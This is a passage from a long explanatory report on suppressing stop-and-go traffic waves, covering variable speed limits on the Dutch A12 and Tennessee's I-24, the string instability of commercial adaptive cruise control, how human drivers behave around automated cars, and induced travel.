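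All these savings are potential. The program is given the whole trip in advance, including waves that have not yet formed, whereas a real controller has to predict them from data that may be three minutes old. Ji and colleagues still consider the benchmark conservative because it treats each car separately, and several smoothing cars together might weaken a wave before it reached the next driver. Averaging speeds also removes some of the individual braking and acceleration that a good controller could prevent.

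The reported field savings of 12% to 16% look high against the benchmark. With perfect foresight and a gap of up to 160 metres, passenger cars on the same road would save 9.8% to 14.1%. A few controlled cars with limited information would have had to save about as much as the ideal plan. This is possible, because the two figures come from different energy models and different months, and the field figure may cover only the traffic closest to the controlled cars. But the comparison is a reason not to apply 12% to 16% to all the traffic on a highway.

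Every trip to Nashville in the benchmark takes the same time as before, so none of the savings come from faster travel. Drivers would brake less and use less fuel.

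## Coordinating human drivers with variable speed limits

A road authority can use signs above the lanes to slow every driver on a stretch of road, and signals on entrance ramps to limit how many vehicles join. People still do the driving, so these systems show what coordination can achieve without automation.

### How a lower limit starves a wave

A stop-and-go wave shrinks when vehicles join its rear more slowly than others leave its front. SPECIALIST, an algorithm from Delft University of Technology, uses speed limits to reduce the rate at which vehicles reach the wave. Hegyi and Hoogendoorn explain in *Dynamic speed limit control to resolve shock waves on freeways* that when drivers on a long stretch slow down together, the number of cars on each kilometre stays the same at first, so the flow falls in proportion to speed.

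Suppose that each lane carries 15 vehicles per kilometre at 110 km/h, or 1,650 vehicles per hour. A wave 1 km long lies ahead, in which 73 vehicles per kilometre move at about 8 km/h. Its front and rear both move backwards at 18 km/h. If signs slow the approaching traffic to 70 km/h, the flow drops to 1,050 vehicles per hour. By the wave-speed formula, the rear then moves backwards at about 8 km/h while the front continues at 18 km/h, and the wave disappears in six minutes. But the signs have to slow every vehicle that would reach the wave in that time, and those vehicles occupy about 7.5 km of road. A wave twice as long would require slowing the traffic on 15 km of road.

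The limits leave behind a band of slow, fairly dense traffic. SPECIALIST releases it from the front, where cars should leave this moving band at a higher flow than they would leave a jam. He, Laval and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* that the method depends on this difference, a form of capacity drop. Without it, the slowed traffic would become another queue that travels upstream without shrinking. They expect the drop only at isolated waves with free-flowing traffic on both sides. When waves follow one another through a long queue, there is no free-flowing traffic to slow and little lost flow to recover.

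### Ramp metering

Ramp metering aims to stop the queue from forming. The three-lane bottleneck described at the start can carry 7,200 vehicles per hour. If 6,300 per hour arrive on the main road and 1,200 on a ramp, a signal that releases one car every 4.5 seconds admits 800 per hour from the ramp, so the merge carries 7,100 and doesn't break down. After an hour, 400 cars are waiting on the ramp. Without the signal, if capacity dropped by 10%, 1,020 would be waiting on the highway.

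A single-file queue of 400 cars is 3 km long, much longer than most ramps. The operator has to spread the queue over several ramps or release cars before it blocks local streets. The drivers on the ramp do all the waiting, while most of the benefit goes to drivers already on the highway.

Lower speed limits can hold back traffic on the main road in a similar way. However, Papageorgiou and De Schutter studied a stretch of the Dutch A12 and concluded that lowering its speed limit reduced its capacity. A limit that stays on too long in heavy traffic could therefore create a bottleneck.

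### The A12 trial

Hegyi and Hoogendoorn tested SPECIALIST on 14 km of the three-lane A12 from September 2009 to February 2010. Gantries 500 to 600 metres apart showed 60 km/h in the controlled area, with 80 and 100 km/h on the approach. The algorithm switched on 242 times in 149 days. In the table, "shock wave" is the researchers' term for a stop-and-go wave.

| | Shock waves | Other jams |
|---|---|---|
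| Activations | 115 | 127 |
| Jams that disappeared | 77% | 41% |
| Estimated saving per activation | 35 vehicle-hours | 2 vehicle-hours |

The often-quoted success rate of nearly 80% covers only waves that the algorithm had judged resolvable. Some of these might have faded anyway. The trial had no comparison group of similar waves left alone, and four in ten of the other jams also disappeared, although the method isn't designed for them.

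The time saving is also an estimate. Hegyi and Hoogendoorn assumed that each jam would otherwise have lasted an hour and let out 1,500 vehicles per hour per lane. If the jams would have ended sooner, the savings would be smaller. On three lanes, 4,500 vehicles would pass through a jam in that hour, so a saving of 35 vehicle-hours is 28 seconds per vehicle. Over the whole trial, the savings average about 29 vehicle-hours a day.

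At first, the slowed traffic often broke down and formed new jams upstream, about one for every three activations. The researchers lowered the target density under the limits from 28 to 26 vehicles per kilometre of lane, and the rate fell to one in fourteen. They had less success in choosing the right jams, because the algorithm had to act before it was clear whether the front of a jam was moving. About half of its activations were for jams at ramps, crashes and other fixed places.

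*Results of field trials with dynamic speed limits in the Netherlands* (2011), a wider evaluation that also covers lower limits in heavy rain, reports that drivers appreciated the changing limits and adapted to them. The A12 trial may still be the only road test of a strategy for suppressing fully developed waves, according to He and colleagues.

### A learned system on Interstate 24

Tennessee's variable speed limit system on Interstate 24 covers 17 miles near Nashville, including the site of the 100-vehicle test, and has 67 gantries about half a mile apart. The signs went live on 20 June 2023 with rules written by engineers, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning took over on 8 March 2024. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the controller in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment…* as the first of its kind on a real road.

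Each gantry is a separate agent, but all 67 share one trained policy. An agent observes five numbers: the speed and occupancy at its own sensor, the same two measures at the next sensor upstream, and the limit that the next gantry downstream intends to post. Occupancy is the share of time that vehicles cover a detector. The agent then chooses 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. Its score in training is

reward = w₁ × adaptability + w₂ × safety + w₃ × mobility

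The adaptability term penalizes high limits in congested traffic. The safety term rewards limits that step down smoothly towards the back of a queue, and the mobility term rewards high limits when traffic allows them. The weights w₁ to w₃ set the importance of each term. *MARVEL* (2023), an earlier paper by the team, gives the full formulas. The team trained eight agents on a simulated 7-mile road with one busy merge, then tested the policy on a model of all 34 westbound gantries.

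Every 30 seconds, the system sets the limits in this order:

1. The gantry furthest downstream chooses first, and each choice passes to the next gantry upstream.
2. A filter removes any limit more than 10 mph above the one downstream, because federal guidance allows drivers to meet drops of only 10 mph at a time. Slowing traffic from 70 to 30 mph therefore takes about two miles.
3. A speed-matching rule corrects some choices of 30 or 70 mph that differ too much from the actual speed of traffic.
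4. Another rule applies the legal maximum, which is below 70 mph on some stretches.
5. A final check removes isolated high limits. If drivers would see 30, 60 and 50 mph in turn, the middle sign changes to 50.

Excluding gantries with lower legal maximums, the learned policy's choices take effect without correction about 98% of the time. Including those gantries lowers the figure to 81% westbound and 87% eastbound.

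The speed-matching rule is the most important difference between the I-24 system and SPECIALIST. Dissolving a wave by reducing the traffic that enters it requires a low limit where traffic is still moving freely. Tennessee's operators wanted limits that drivers could understand from the traffic around them, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out some designs for dissolving waves. The I-24 system mainly warns drivers of slow traffic ahead.

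The learned system warns drivers of slow traffic more reliably than the rule-based algorithm it replaced. Zhang and colleagues ran the old algorithm offline on data from 15 weekday mornings in June 2024 and checked both against speeds from the I-24 MOTION cameras. When traffic between two gantries fell below 30 mph, the learned system had shown 30 mph at the upstream gantry 88.6% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the old algorithm. About 1.6% of the learned system's 30 mph warnings were false, almost the same as for the old algorithm. With the more detailed camera data as input, the learned system would have reached 94%, so delayed and averaged radar data cause much of the remaining error.

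The learned system also reacted to crashes and other unexpected congestion in less than a minute on average. The old rules took 2.15 minutes, so the delay fell by 75%. Staff at the control centre typically logged such events more than nine minutes after they began.

### Did the signs prevent crashes?

Zhang and colleagues report preliminary reductions of 26% in crashes and 50% in secondary crashes, which result from an earlier crash. In the year after the signs went live, crashes while they showed a reduced limit fell 14%, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month, and crashes at other times rose 12%, from 23.6 to 26.5 a month. The 26% seems to come from adding these two percentages together, although the total hardly changed, at about 42 crashes a month. Vanderbilt University's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* gives the two changes separately.

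These figures also don't isolate the effect of the learned system, which ran for only the last three and a half months of that year. Comparing one year with the next can't separate the effect of the signs from that of other changes. Traffic grew by 6.6%, and signs that close individual lanes went live at the same time. An unusually bad year also tends to be followed by a better one even if nothing changes. Crash records are incomplete too. Castro and Barbour (2025), in *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)*, report that over about five months, 36% of the crashes captured by I-24 MOTION appeared in neither of the state's databases.

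Their evaluation for the Tennessee Department of Transportation separates the phases of the project and compares each with the same months in earlier years.

| Phase | All primary crashes | Rear-end crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Signs go live, June–September 2023 | 448 → 369 (−18%) | 198 → 164 (−17%) |
| Rule-based decision system, September 2023–February 2024 | 827 → 822 (−1%) | 359 → 359 (0%) |
| Learned system, March–December 2024 | 1,528 → 1,283 (−16%) | 662 → 510 (−23%) |

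The last row is encouraging, especially as crashes on two nearby highways rose by 9% and 19% in the first year of the signs. But the first two rows show how much the result can vary between periods with no learned controller. Serious-injury crashes also rose from 27 to 30 in the learned phase, although such small numbers are weak evidence.

Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, used three other highway sections around Nashville to predict how many crashes I-24 would have had without the signs. Rear-end crashes were 14% below the prediction, and sideswipes were 3% below. Gu and Han also claim an 18% reduction in serious-injury crashes, but their table lists 34 such crashes against a predicted 29, which would be an increase. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee's I-24 Smart Corridor* (2026)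 repeats the 18% figure, but as a reduction in all crashes.

Gu and Han found that secondary crashes fell by 20%, from 97 to 78, a much smaller improvement than Zhang and colleagues found over nearly the same two years. The following year, secondary crashes rose back to 96.

Fewer rear-end crashes are still plausible, because drivers who know about a queue have longer to brake. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026) reports that the system, in Virginia, reduced the rate of rear-end crashes by 9% and the rate of fatal and injury crashes by 22%.

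### No clear gain in travel time

Gu and Han report that peak-hour trips towards Nashville took 29.7 minutes in the year before the signs, 32.5 minutes in the first year with them and 31.4 in the second. Congestion began 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer, which they attribute partly to cautious settings. Traffic was also heavier, and trips had already been getting longer before the signs were installed, so the signs may not have caused the slowdown.

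Castro and Barbour found almost no change in travel time across the whole weekday. Because traffic had grown by 8%, they concluded that the road was carrying more vehicles more efficiently. That doesn't follow, because the 8% compares all of 2022 with all of 2023, although the signs ran for only half of 2023, and traffic can grow at hours when the road has spare capacity. Showing a gain in throughput would require measuring flow through the bottlenecks at peak times.

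This uncertainty also affects estimates of the project's value. Castro and Barbour calculate benefits of almost $5 for each dollar of cost, while Gu and Han calculate $1.13. Both estimates depend mainly on crashes avoided, and Gu and Han count no savings from reduced delay.

### Why a few obedient drivers matter

On the A12, drivers under the 60 km/h signs averaged 83 km/h where traffic was lighter and 75 km/h where it was denser. In the wave example above, slowing traffic to 83 km/h instead of 70 would raise the time needed to clear the wave from six minutes to nine, and the length of road from 7.5 km to 13.5 km. Partial compliance can still clear a wave, but only if there is enough road upstream.

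Variable speed limits can work without everyone obeying them, because a slow car also slows the drivers stuck behind it. If one driver in 20 keeps to 60 km/h and each lane has 15 vehicles per kilometre, there is an obedient car every 1.3 km in each lane on average. A driver doing 110 km/h would catch up with one in about a minute and a half. Passing it is hard in dense traffic but easier in lighter traffic, so the signs have the least effect in the conditions where a controller has to act early. Zhang and colleagues trained their system on the assumption that only 5% of drivers would choose to comply.

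Gu and Han measured compliance on I-24 by comparing the average speed in each lane with the posted limit, allowing a margin of 5 mph. Compliance was nearly perfect in the slow lane and lowest in the fast lane, and drivers heading to work in Nashville complied less than those going home. But a driver stuck in a queue complies by this measure even without looking at the sign. Limits that follow the speed of traffic make this problem worse, because drivers can often comply without changing their speed.

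Gu and Han recommend police or camera enforcement during congestion, and warn that drivers may otherwise get used to ignoring the signs. A vehicle on the road can be harder to ignore than a sign, and He and colleagues note that Californian police sometimes swerve across a freeway to hold back fast traffic.

### What automated vehicles would add

A connected automated vehicle would follow a speed command exactly, without needing cameras or fines to enforce it. It could also receive a new command between gantries. A human driver who has just passed a sign won't see another for half a kilometre or more, and a wave takes nearly two minutes to travel that far. Signs change the speed limit in steps of 10 mph or more, whereas a vehicle can adjust its speed continuously. In *A cooperative system based variable speed limit control algorithm against jam waves*, Hegyi, Netten and colleagues extended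 SPECIALIST to use data exchanged between vehicles and the road.

With few equipped vehicles, perfect obedience may achieve less than a sign that everyone can see. Wei, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Speed Limit Control of Connected Automated Vehicles in Freeway Networks*, model free-flowing traffic in which only the equipped share p receives the limit:

average speed = (1 − p) × human speed + p × commanded speed

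If people drive at 110 km/h and 20% of vehicles slow to 60, the average falls only to 100 km/h, well above the 75 to 83 km/h achieved with the A12 signs. The formula ignores drivers who get stuck behind the slower cars, so it probably understates the effect in busy traffic. The controller also needs an estimate of p, the share of vehicles that slow down, which varies by location. If the estimate is 30% but the true share is 20%, the controller will predict an average of 95 km/h and let too many vehicles reach the wave. Wei and colleagues therefore choose speeds that work for a range of possible shares.

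Better compliance with the speed limits wouldn't help an algorithm identify which jams it can clear, nor would it create free road upstream of a long queue or raise the capacity of the next bottleneck. When the A12 researchers changed SPECIALIST's settings so that it could act on more waves, new jams downstream rose from almost none to about one for every seven activations.

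## Automated vehicles already in traffic and the drivers around them

Most automation on highways today is adaptive cruise control (ACC), which more than 20 manufacturers offered by 2020, according to *Fundamental Diagrams of Commercial Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021). Ordinary ACC involves no coordination, so researchers can use it to measure the effect of automation alone, in cars people already own.

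### Seven production models

Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. A lead car changed speed on a set schedule while the test car followed with ACC on, and satellite receivers tracked both cars. In some runs, the lead car held several speeds between 35 and 75 mph for a minute each. In others, it slowed by 6 to 20 mph for five seconds and then sped up. After more than 1,200 miles of driving, the team fitted the linear cruise-control rule, with a sensor delay added, to each car at its shortest and longest gap settings. All 14 fitted models were string unstable.

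An eight-car test confirmed the result for one car model. Seven identical sedans on the shortest following setting trailed a computer-controlled lead car at 50 mph. When the lead car slowed by 6 mph, each sedan braked harder than the one ahead of it. The last one slowed by 25 mph, fell below its ACC's minimum speed, and returned control to its driver. On average, the disturbance grew by 23% per car. The fitted model had predicted that the last car would slow only to just under 34 mph, so the fitted models may understate how unstable the real cars are.

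The fitted values can also be used to calculate how much road these cars would take up. The table gives the resulting capacity and string stability, assuming cars 5 metres long. The stability figure is k₁T² + 2k₂T, which must be at least 2 for string stability. The last column assumes human drivers keep a gap of 1.4 seconds plus 2 metres.

| | ACC, shortest setting | ACC, longest setting | Human drivers |
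|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gap at 30 m/s | 0.95 to 1.3 s | 1.9 to 2.4 s | 1.5 s |
| Stability figure | 0.30 to 0.59 | 0.56 to 0.89 | – |
| Steady flow at 30 m/s (vehicles per hour) | 2,460 to 3,210 | 1,380 to 1,710 | 2,200 |
| Steady flow at 15 m/s (vehicles per hour) | 1,880 to 2,380 | 1,110 to 1,480 | 1,930 |

At 30 m/s, a lane filled with an equal mix of the seven models would carry about 30% more traffic than a lane of human drivers if everyone chose the shortest setting, and about 31% less if everyone chose the longest. If drivers used only these two settings, capacity would fall below the human level once about a third of them chose the longer one. The higher flows would also be hard to sustain, because they require steady traffic and these cars amplify every disturbance.

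The short setting loses much of its advantage at 15 m/s. The fitted models include a standstill distance of 5 to 15 metres, which takes up a larger share of the road when traffic is slow. ACC on a short setting might therefore delay a breakdown but do little to clear the queue afterwards.

A longer gap should make a car more stable, but all seven cars also respond more weakly at the longest gap setting. Their gain on the speed difference, k₂, is 14% to 51% lower than at the shortest setting. If the sedan from the eight-car test kept its short-setting gains at the long gap, its stability figure would be 1.61 instead of 0.74, which is much closer to 2 but still below it.

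### Other makes and longer gaps

*Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) reviews later tests on other makes. At the AstaZero track in Sweden, five ACC cars from four manufacturers took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to react to the car ahead and showed clear signs of string instability. Ciuffo and colleagues found the same problem in ten cars at the ZalaZONE track in Hungary in 2021.

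Slow reactions explain much of the instability. If the car ahead brakes at 3 m/s² and the ACC car begins to respond 1.7 seconds later, the car ahead is already 5 m/s slower by then and the gap has shrunk by more than 4 metres. The ACC car then has to brake harder to recover the lost distance.

The evidence on longer gaps is mixed. Korbmacher and colleagues report that OpenACC, a public collection of data from several European experiments, shows instability at short settings and more stable behavior at long ones. Gunter and colleagues found instability at both, although disturbances usually grew more slowly at the long setting. Their result for the long setting comes from fitted models, because the eight-car test used only the shortest setting. The evidence of instability at short settings is stronger, since several teams have found it on different cars.

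Tests with identical cars may also exaggerate the problem. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* cites work by Montanino and colleagues showing that a model in which all vehicles behave alike can overestimate instability in mixed traffic. When cars differ in the wave period they respond to most strongly, they don't all amplify the same wave.

These tests also don't prove that ACC is worse than human driving. Gunter and colleagues did not test human drivers, and they warn that ACC might still amplify disturbances less than people do. The human drivers on the Arizona ring, for example, produced waves within three minutes. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a road test in which three ACC cars drove between two human-driven ones, and the researchers concluded that ACC harmed both stability and energy efficiency. This is some evidence against ACC, but a single short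 line of cars is too little to settle the comparison for traffic as a whole.

### The effect on capacity

The change in capacity depends mainly on the gap that drivers select. The 16 volunteers in PATH's road test chose an average of 1.54 seconds with ACC. At 30 m/s, that gives about 2,110 vehicles per hour, 4% below the human figure in the table. Two field studies in Korbmacher and colleagues' review also found longer headways with ACC. Viti and colleagues followed 20 Volkswagen Passats for six months and found that headways were longer on average but varied less. Schakel and colleagues studied eight drivers in four ACC models and found the increase in dense traffic, which suggests a loss of capacity.

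Shang and Stern (2021) found that commercial adaptive cruise control (ACC) tends to keep longer gaps than typical human drivers, which reduces the maximum throughput of a road. They expected the effect to grow as more cars use ACC. Shang and Wang (2026) cite the study in *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control*.

The loss would be modest at first. Based on the values in the table, capacity would fall by about 8% if one car in five used ACC at the longest setting. If those drivers chose the volunteers' average gap instead, it would fall by less than 1%, too little to notice among day-to-day changes.

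Early simulations were far more optimistic because they assumed better controllers. Korbmacher and colleagues describe one estimate that traffic flow would improve by 13% if 40% of vehicles used ACC with a 1-second gap. Treiber and Helbing calculated that ACC on only 20% of vehicles could almost eliminate congestion. Both results may be correct for the cars modeled, but production cars respond more slowly and many drivers choose longer gaps.

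### Why manufacturers tune for comfort

Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that manufacturers put the individual driver's comfort first and accept slow responses as a result. A controller with strong gains reacts to every small speed change ahead and to errors in the radar signal, so the occupants feel the car brake and accelerate frequently. A slower controller filters out these changes and errors, which makes the ride feel smoother in most driving, but it has to brake harder when the car ahead slows down for longer.

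A buyer can judge a car's ride on a test drive, but the traffic waves it passes on affect the drivers behind it. Route choice involves the same conflict between individual and shared interests. A manufacturer that made its cars more string stable but less comfortable would improve other people's journeys but might lose customers.

Safety is another reason for long gaps. The international standard for ACC, ISO 15622, covers gaps from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds, and guidelines from the German motoring club ADAC recommend 1.8 seconds, according to Korbmacher and colleagues. If every car kept 1.8 seconds plus 2 metres at 30 m/s, a lane would carry about 1,770 vehicles per hour. A manufacturer presumably also has more to fear from rear-end collisions, which people may blame on its software, than from a traffic jam that nobody traces back to it.

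### Electric cars and higher levels of automation

Electric cars could follow at shorter stable gaps because their motors deliver full torque at once and can also slow the car. In car-following theory, cutting the response delay from 0.5 seconds to 0.2 would reduce the shortest stable gap from 1 second to 0.4 for a car that relies only on its own sensors. The software would still have to respond strongly enough to achieve that gap.

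Geffen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles*, compared electric and combustion cars in the OpenACC data. They split 59 lines of vehicles into pairs and kept those whose follower used ACC, leaving 269 pairs with an electric follower and 57 with a combustion one. Because a follower can look smooth simply because its leader was, they then looked for cases in which the lead cars drove in similar ways, using a method that stretches and compresses two recordings in time to compare them.

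The electric cars kept shorter gaps, which would raise road capacity, and varied their speed less, which would weaken traffic waves. They also had over 85% fewer critical safety events, and emissions for a whole line of cars were up to 26.2% lower.

The comparison can't show that the electric motor was responsible, because manufacturers may program their electric models differently. The 326 pairs are also not independent tests, since cars in the same line experience the same disturbances. Smoother driving doesn't prove string stability. A car that adds 5% to each disturbance is much better than one that adds 23%, but a line of 15 cars that each add 5% would still double a disturbance. The OpenACC data date from 2021 or earlier, so they don't describe the newest driver-assistance systems.

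Evidence on more highly automated cars, which include driverless taxis, covers how each car follows others rather than how much traffic a highway carries. Geffen and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Hu and colleagues in which cars at SAE levels 4 and 5 kept longer headways than human-driven cars and stopped further from the car in front. Both differences would lower highway capacity if every car drove this way.

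*Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* gives a less negative picture. It uses large-scale recordings of automated and human-driven cars, divided into the four possible pairings of leader and follower. The researchers fitted the same standard car-following equation to each short recording, then linked the fitted values to the traffic conditions at the time. This lets them simulate a car that follows differently in slow and fast traffic.

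In these simulations, automated cars lower the steady flow at low speeds and raise it at medium and high speeds. This can happen when they keep a longer standstill distance but a shorter time gap than human drivers. Suppose human drivers keep a standstill distance of 7 metres and a time gap of 1.4 seconds, while automated cars keep 10 metres and 1.2 seconds. At 30 m/s, a lane then carries about 2,350 automated cars per hour, compared with 2,200 human-driven cars. At 5 m/s, it carries about 1,130 automated cars, compared with 1,290 human-driven cars.

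On a simulated ring road, fully automated traffic had the lowest flow of all the mixtures once it was congested, so its benefit depends on preventing congestion. Automated followers were also more likely to amplify slow disturbances in most of the conditions tested. The simulations include no lane changes, so they leave out much of what human drivers do around these cars.

### Drivers who move into the gap

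Other drivers tend to move into a long gap in dense traffic. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2019 test by Knoop and colleagues in which seven cars with adaptive cruise control and lane centring drove in a line on public roads for almost 500 km. Aggressive lane changes by other drivers made it hard to keep the line together. Lines of more than three or four cars also became so unstable that they risked collisions when speeds fluctuated.

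The fitted values for the sedan in the eight-car test show what would happen if a car moved into the middle of the gap at 30 m/s and kept pace with the traffic.

| | Shortest setting | Longest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Gap before the cut-in | 33 m | 68 m |
| Gap after the cut-in | 14 m | 31 m |
| First braking response | 1.0 m/s² | 0.4 m/s² |
| Largest loss of speed | 1.8 m/s (4 mph) | 1.6 m/s (3.6 mph) |

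The longer setting makes the braking gentler, but the sedan loses almost as much speed because it has a larger gap to restore. This calculation leaves out the sensor delay, which would make the loss slightly larger. A 4 mph slowdown is two-thirds the size of the one that started the wave in the eight-car test. If it grew by the same 23% per car, the seventh ACC car would slow by about 14 mph. So one ordinary lane change could start a serious wave in a line of these cars, even without a merge or a careless driver.

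A cut-in only briefly recovers the capacity that a long gap wastes. After each one, the ACC car drops back until it has its full gap again, and the cars behind it drop back too. At the sedan's longest setting, one cut-in delays each of them by 2.4 seconds. Reopening the gap takes about 36 seconds if the sedan drives 1 m/s slower than the car in front. When cut-ins come more often than that, the gap stays partly filled and the lane carries more cars, but the ACC car keeps slowing down.

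Changing lanes into a 68-metre gap can be reasonable. The gap has plenty of room for another car, and a driver approaching an exit may have no better choice.

### Closer and riskier driving

People may also follow automated cars more closely than they follow one another. Recordings from Lyft's automated test cars show shorter headways behind them than behind human-driven cars. The difference comes partly from a change in human behavior and partly because a short gap is easier to hold behind a car that drives steadily. This gives some support to Hussain and colleagues' assumption, in their examples with larger early capacity gains, that human drivers follow automated cars at 1.2 seconds instead of 1.8.

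Drivers may also copy the cars around them. In a simulator experiment, participants drove the same route three times with different shares of automated cars, which kept shorter gaps than the simulated human drivers. As the share of automated cars rose, participants shortened their own gaps and held steadier speeds. Such imitation would add to the capacity gain from automated cars that keep short gaps. Automated cars that keep long gaps might likewise lead people to leave more room, but the experiment didn't test that.

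Habits can also carry over when the driver takes back control. In another simulator study, 32 participants rode in an automated car that followed the car ahead at either 0.5 or 1.5 seconds, then drove it themselves. In all conditions, they followed more closely than they had when driving manually before the automation, and they seemed unaware of the change.

Shorter human gaps raise capacity but make traffic less stable if drivers react no faster. At a gap of 1.4 seconds, a driver with k₁ = 0.2 and k₂ = 0.6 has a stability figure of 2.07 and slightly damps disturbances. At 0.8 seconds the figure falls to 1.09, and the same driver amplifies them. Tailgating a wave-smoothing car can therefore cancel some of the smoothing. The car reduces the disturbance that reaches the driver behind it, but at a shorter gap that driver passes on a larger share of it.

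Some drivers take more risks around cars they believe to be automated. In the Netherlands, *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* tested 18 drivers in a controlled environment. The drivers encountered a normal car and a "Wizard of Oz" car, which appeared to drive itself but had a hidden human driver. They accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of the apparently automated car. A person drove both cars, so the difference came at least partly from what the participants believed.

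This could improve or worsen traffic flow. If cars on the main road arrive at random at 1,200 per hour, 26% of the intervals between them are longer than 4 seconds and 31% are longer than 3.5. A driver who accepts 3.5 seconds instead of 4 will therefore wait less at a merge. But if the automated car has to brake each time, it slows the drivers behind it.

Ma and Zhang (2022), in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, classified 36 drivers as aggressive, moderate or defensive and showed them encounters with human-driven and automated cars in an online experiment. The aggressive and moderate drivers felt more anxious about the automated cars and were more likely to choose an aggressive response. Questionnaire answers are weaker evidence than actual driving, because choosing an aggressive response carries no risk of a collision. Anxiety also suggests a motive other than confidence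 that an automated car will give way, and it might fade as people get used to these cars.

A research project in Germany may help separate these motives. Benjamin Seibold, a mathematician at Temple University who worked on the Arizona ring experiment, is a guest researcher at Fraunhofer ITWM. According to idw's *Forschen gegen den Phantomstau* (2026), the team is using the institute's RODOS driving simulator to study how human behavior, automation and traffic flow affect one another. In a simulator, researchers can put every participant behind the same slow, steady car, which is almost impossible on a real highway. They can also test whether drivers are less inclined to fill the gap ahead of that car if they know why it is there.

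### Shorter gaps, separate lanes or better tuning

Shorter gaps would reduce cut-ins and raise capacity, but production adaptive cruise control (ACC) is least stable at its shortest settings. With the controller gains the sedan uses at its short setting, a line of cars would need a time gap of about 2.5 seconds to be stable, even without the sensor delay. Cars could follow more closely if they exchanged radio messages, as in cooperative ACC (CACC), but few have the equipment. Korbmacher and colleagues therefore recommend improving controllers that rely only on sensors rather than waiting for CACC.

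A managed lane would keep out most unequipped drivers and so reduce cut-ins. Xiao and colleagues' simulations suggest that its benefits can outweigh its drawbacks only when around 30% of vehicles qualify. It would also put today's ACC cars directly behind one another. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* reports simulations in which such grouping also makes flow fall more sharply once traffic passes its critical density. A managed lane therefore makes sense for CACC cars that damp waves, but could make traffic worse if used by ACC cars that amplify them.

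Better tuning avoids both problems and needs no new hardware. Shang and Wang propose changing only the point at which a car switches between ordinary cruise control, which holds the speed the driver has set, and ACC. In their model, the car blends the two modes around a switching distance that grows with speed:

switching distance = s₀ + τ_c × speed

s₀ is the distance at a standstill and τ_c is a time in seconds. The car uses ACC well below the switching distance and cruise control well above it. Where the two modes overlap, cruise control pulls the car towards its set speed, so the car settles closer to its leader than it would under ACC alone.

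Suppose traffic moves 5 m/s slower than the set speed and cruise control calls for an acceleration of 0.5 m/s². If both modes are weighted equally, ACC must call for braking of 0.5 m/s² to keep the speed constant. With k₁ = 0.05, it does so when the gap is 10 metres shorter than its target. The cruise-control part also does not respond to small speed changes ahead, so the car copies fewer of them.

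Shang and Wang conclude that commercial cars switch to ACC at too great a distance. In their simulations, a lower threshold raised throughput by up to 58.6% and cut speed variation by up to 39.7%. That throughput gain is equivalent to a 37% shorter average headway, so it comes largely from cars following more closely than the gap setting specifies. Their safety condition assumes that both cars can brake equally hard. In steady traffic, it only requires τ_c to be at least as long as the car's reaction delay. A car with worn tyres behind one with good brakes would need more room. Drivers who had chosen a long gap might also object when the car didn't keep it.

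If most cars amplify a disturbance by 23%, as the sedans did, one car that halves it can offset about three of them. Retuning a quarter of the cars would then be enough to stop waves from growing, provided that the retuned cars were evenly spread and other drivers left them room. The Interstate 24 experiment showed that researchers can change how a factory ACC system drives by adjusting only its speed and gap settings, but most owners have no reason to make such changes themselves.

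Manufacturers have little reason to do it either, unless every competitor has to. Ciuffo and colleagues proposed requirements that would make ACC systems string stable. A regulator could test a car as Gunter and colleagues did, by having it follow a lead car through a series of small slowdowns and checking whether it slows down more than the lead car. The test would have to cover every gap setting, since a car could pass at the longest setting and still amplify waves at the one its owner uses.

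## Whether new traffic fills the extra capacity

Most studies of traffic flow, such as Liu and colleagues' simulations of State Route 99, hold the number of trips fixed. But when a road becomes faster, some people who had avoided the rush hour return to it, some switch from other routes or from the train, and over the years some take jobs further from home. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Can We Build Our Way Out of Urban Traffic Congestion?* defines induced travel as the increase in vehicle miles that results from added highway capacity.

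Suppose extra capacity cuts a trip from 30 minutes to 24. New drivers arrive and slow the road down again, until the trip is no longer worthwhile for anyone else. Almost all of the saving disappears if a great many people would travel at 29 minutes but not at 30, while most of it remains if there are few such people. Drivers drawn by the shorter trip can't by themselves make it longer than 30 minutes, because they wouldn't travel if it took that long. The road would become slower than before only if something else made people want to drive more at the same speed.

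### Roads and driving in 228 American cities

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1962 that rush-hour traffic on urban expressways rises to fill their capacity. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, tested a version of this idea with data from 228 US metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. They estimated an elasticity, which is the percentage by which driving on interstate highways rises when the length of interstate lanes rises by 1%. An elasticity of 1 means traffic grows in proportion to road space.

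The effect of roads on driving is hard to measure because governments don't place roads at random. A simple comparison of cities exaggerates the effect if governments build where they expect growth, and understates it if they build to help declining cities. Duranton and Turner therefore used three methods. One compared cities with one another and gave an elasticity of 0.86. Another compared changes over ten years and gave 1.00.

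Their preferred estimate uses old maps to predict how much interstate highway each city has today. The maps show explorers' routes from 1835 to 1850, railways in 1898 and a 1947 plan for the interstate system. After allowing for population and geography, an 1898 railway has no obvious link to how much people want to drive a century later, except through the roads that followed its route. The estimated elasticity is 1.03, with a margin of error from about 0.8 to 1.25, so the result is compatible with drivers keeping some of the benefit.

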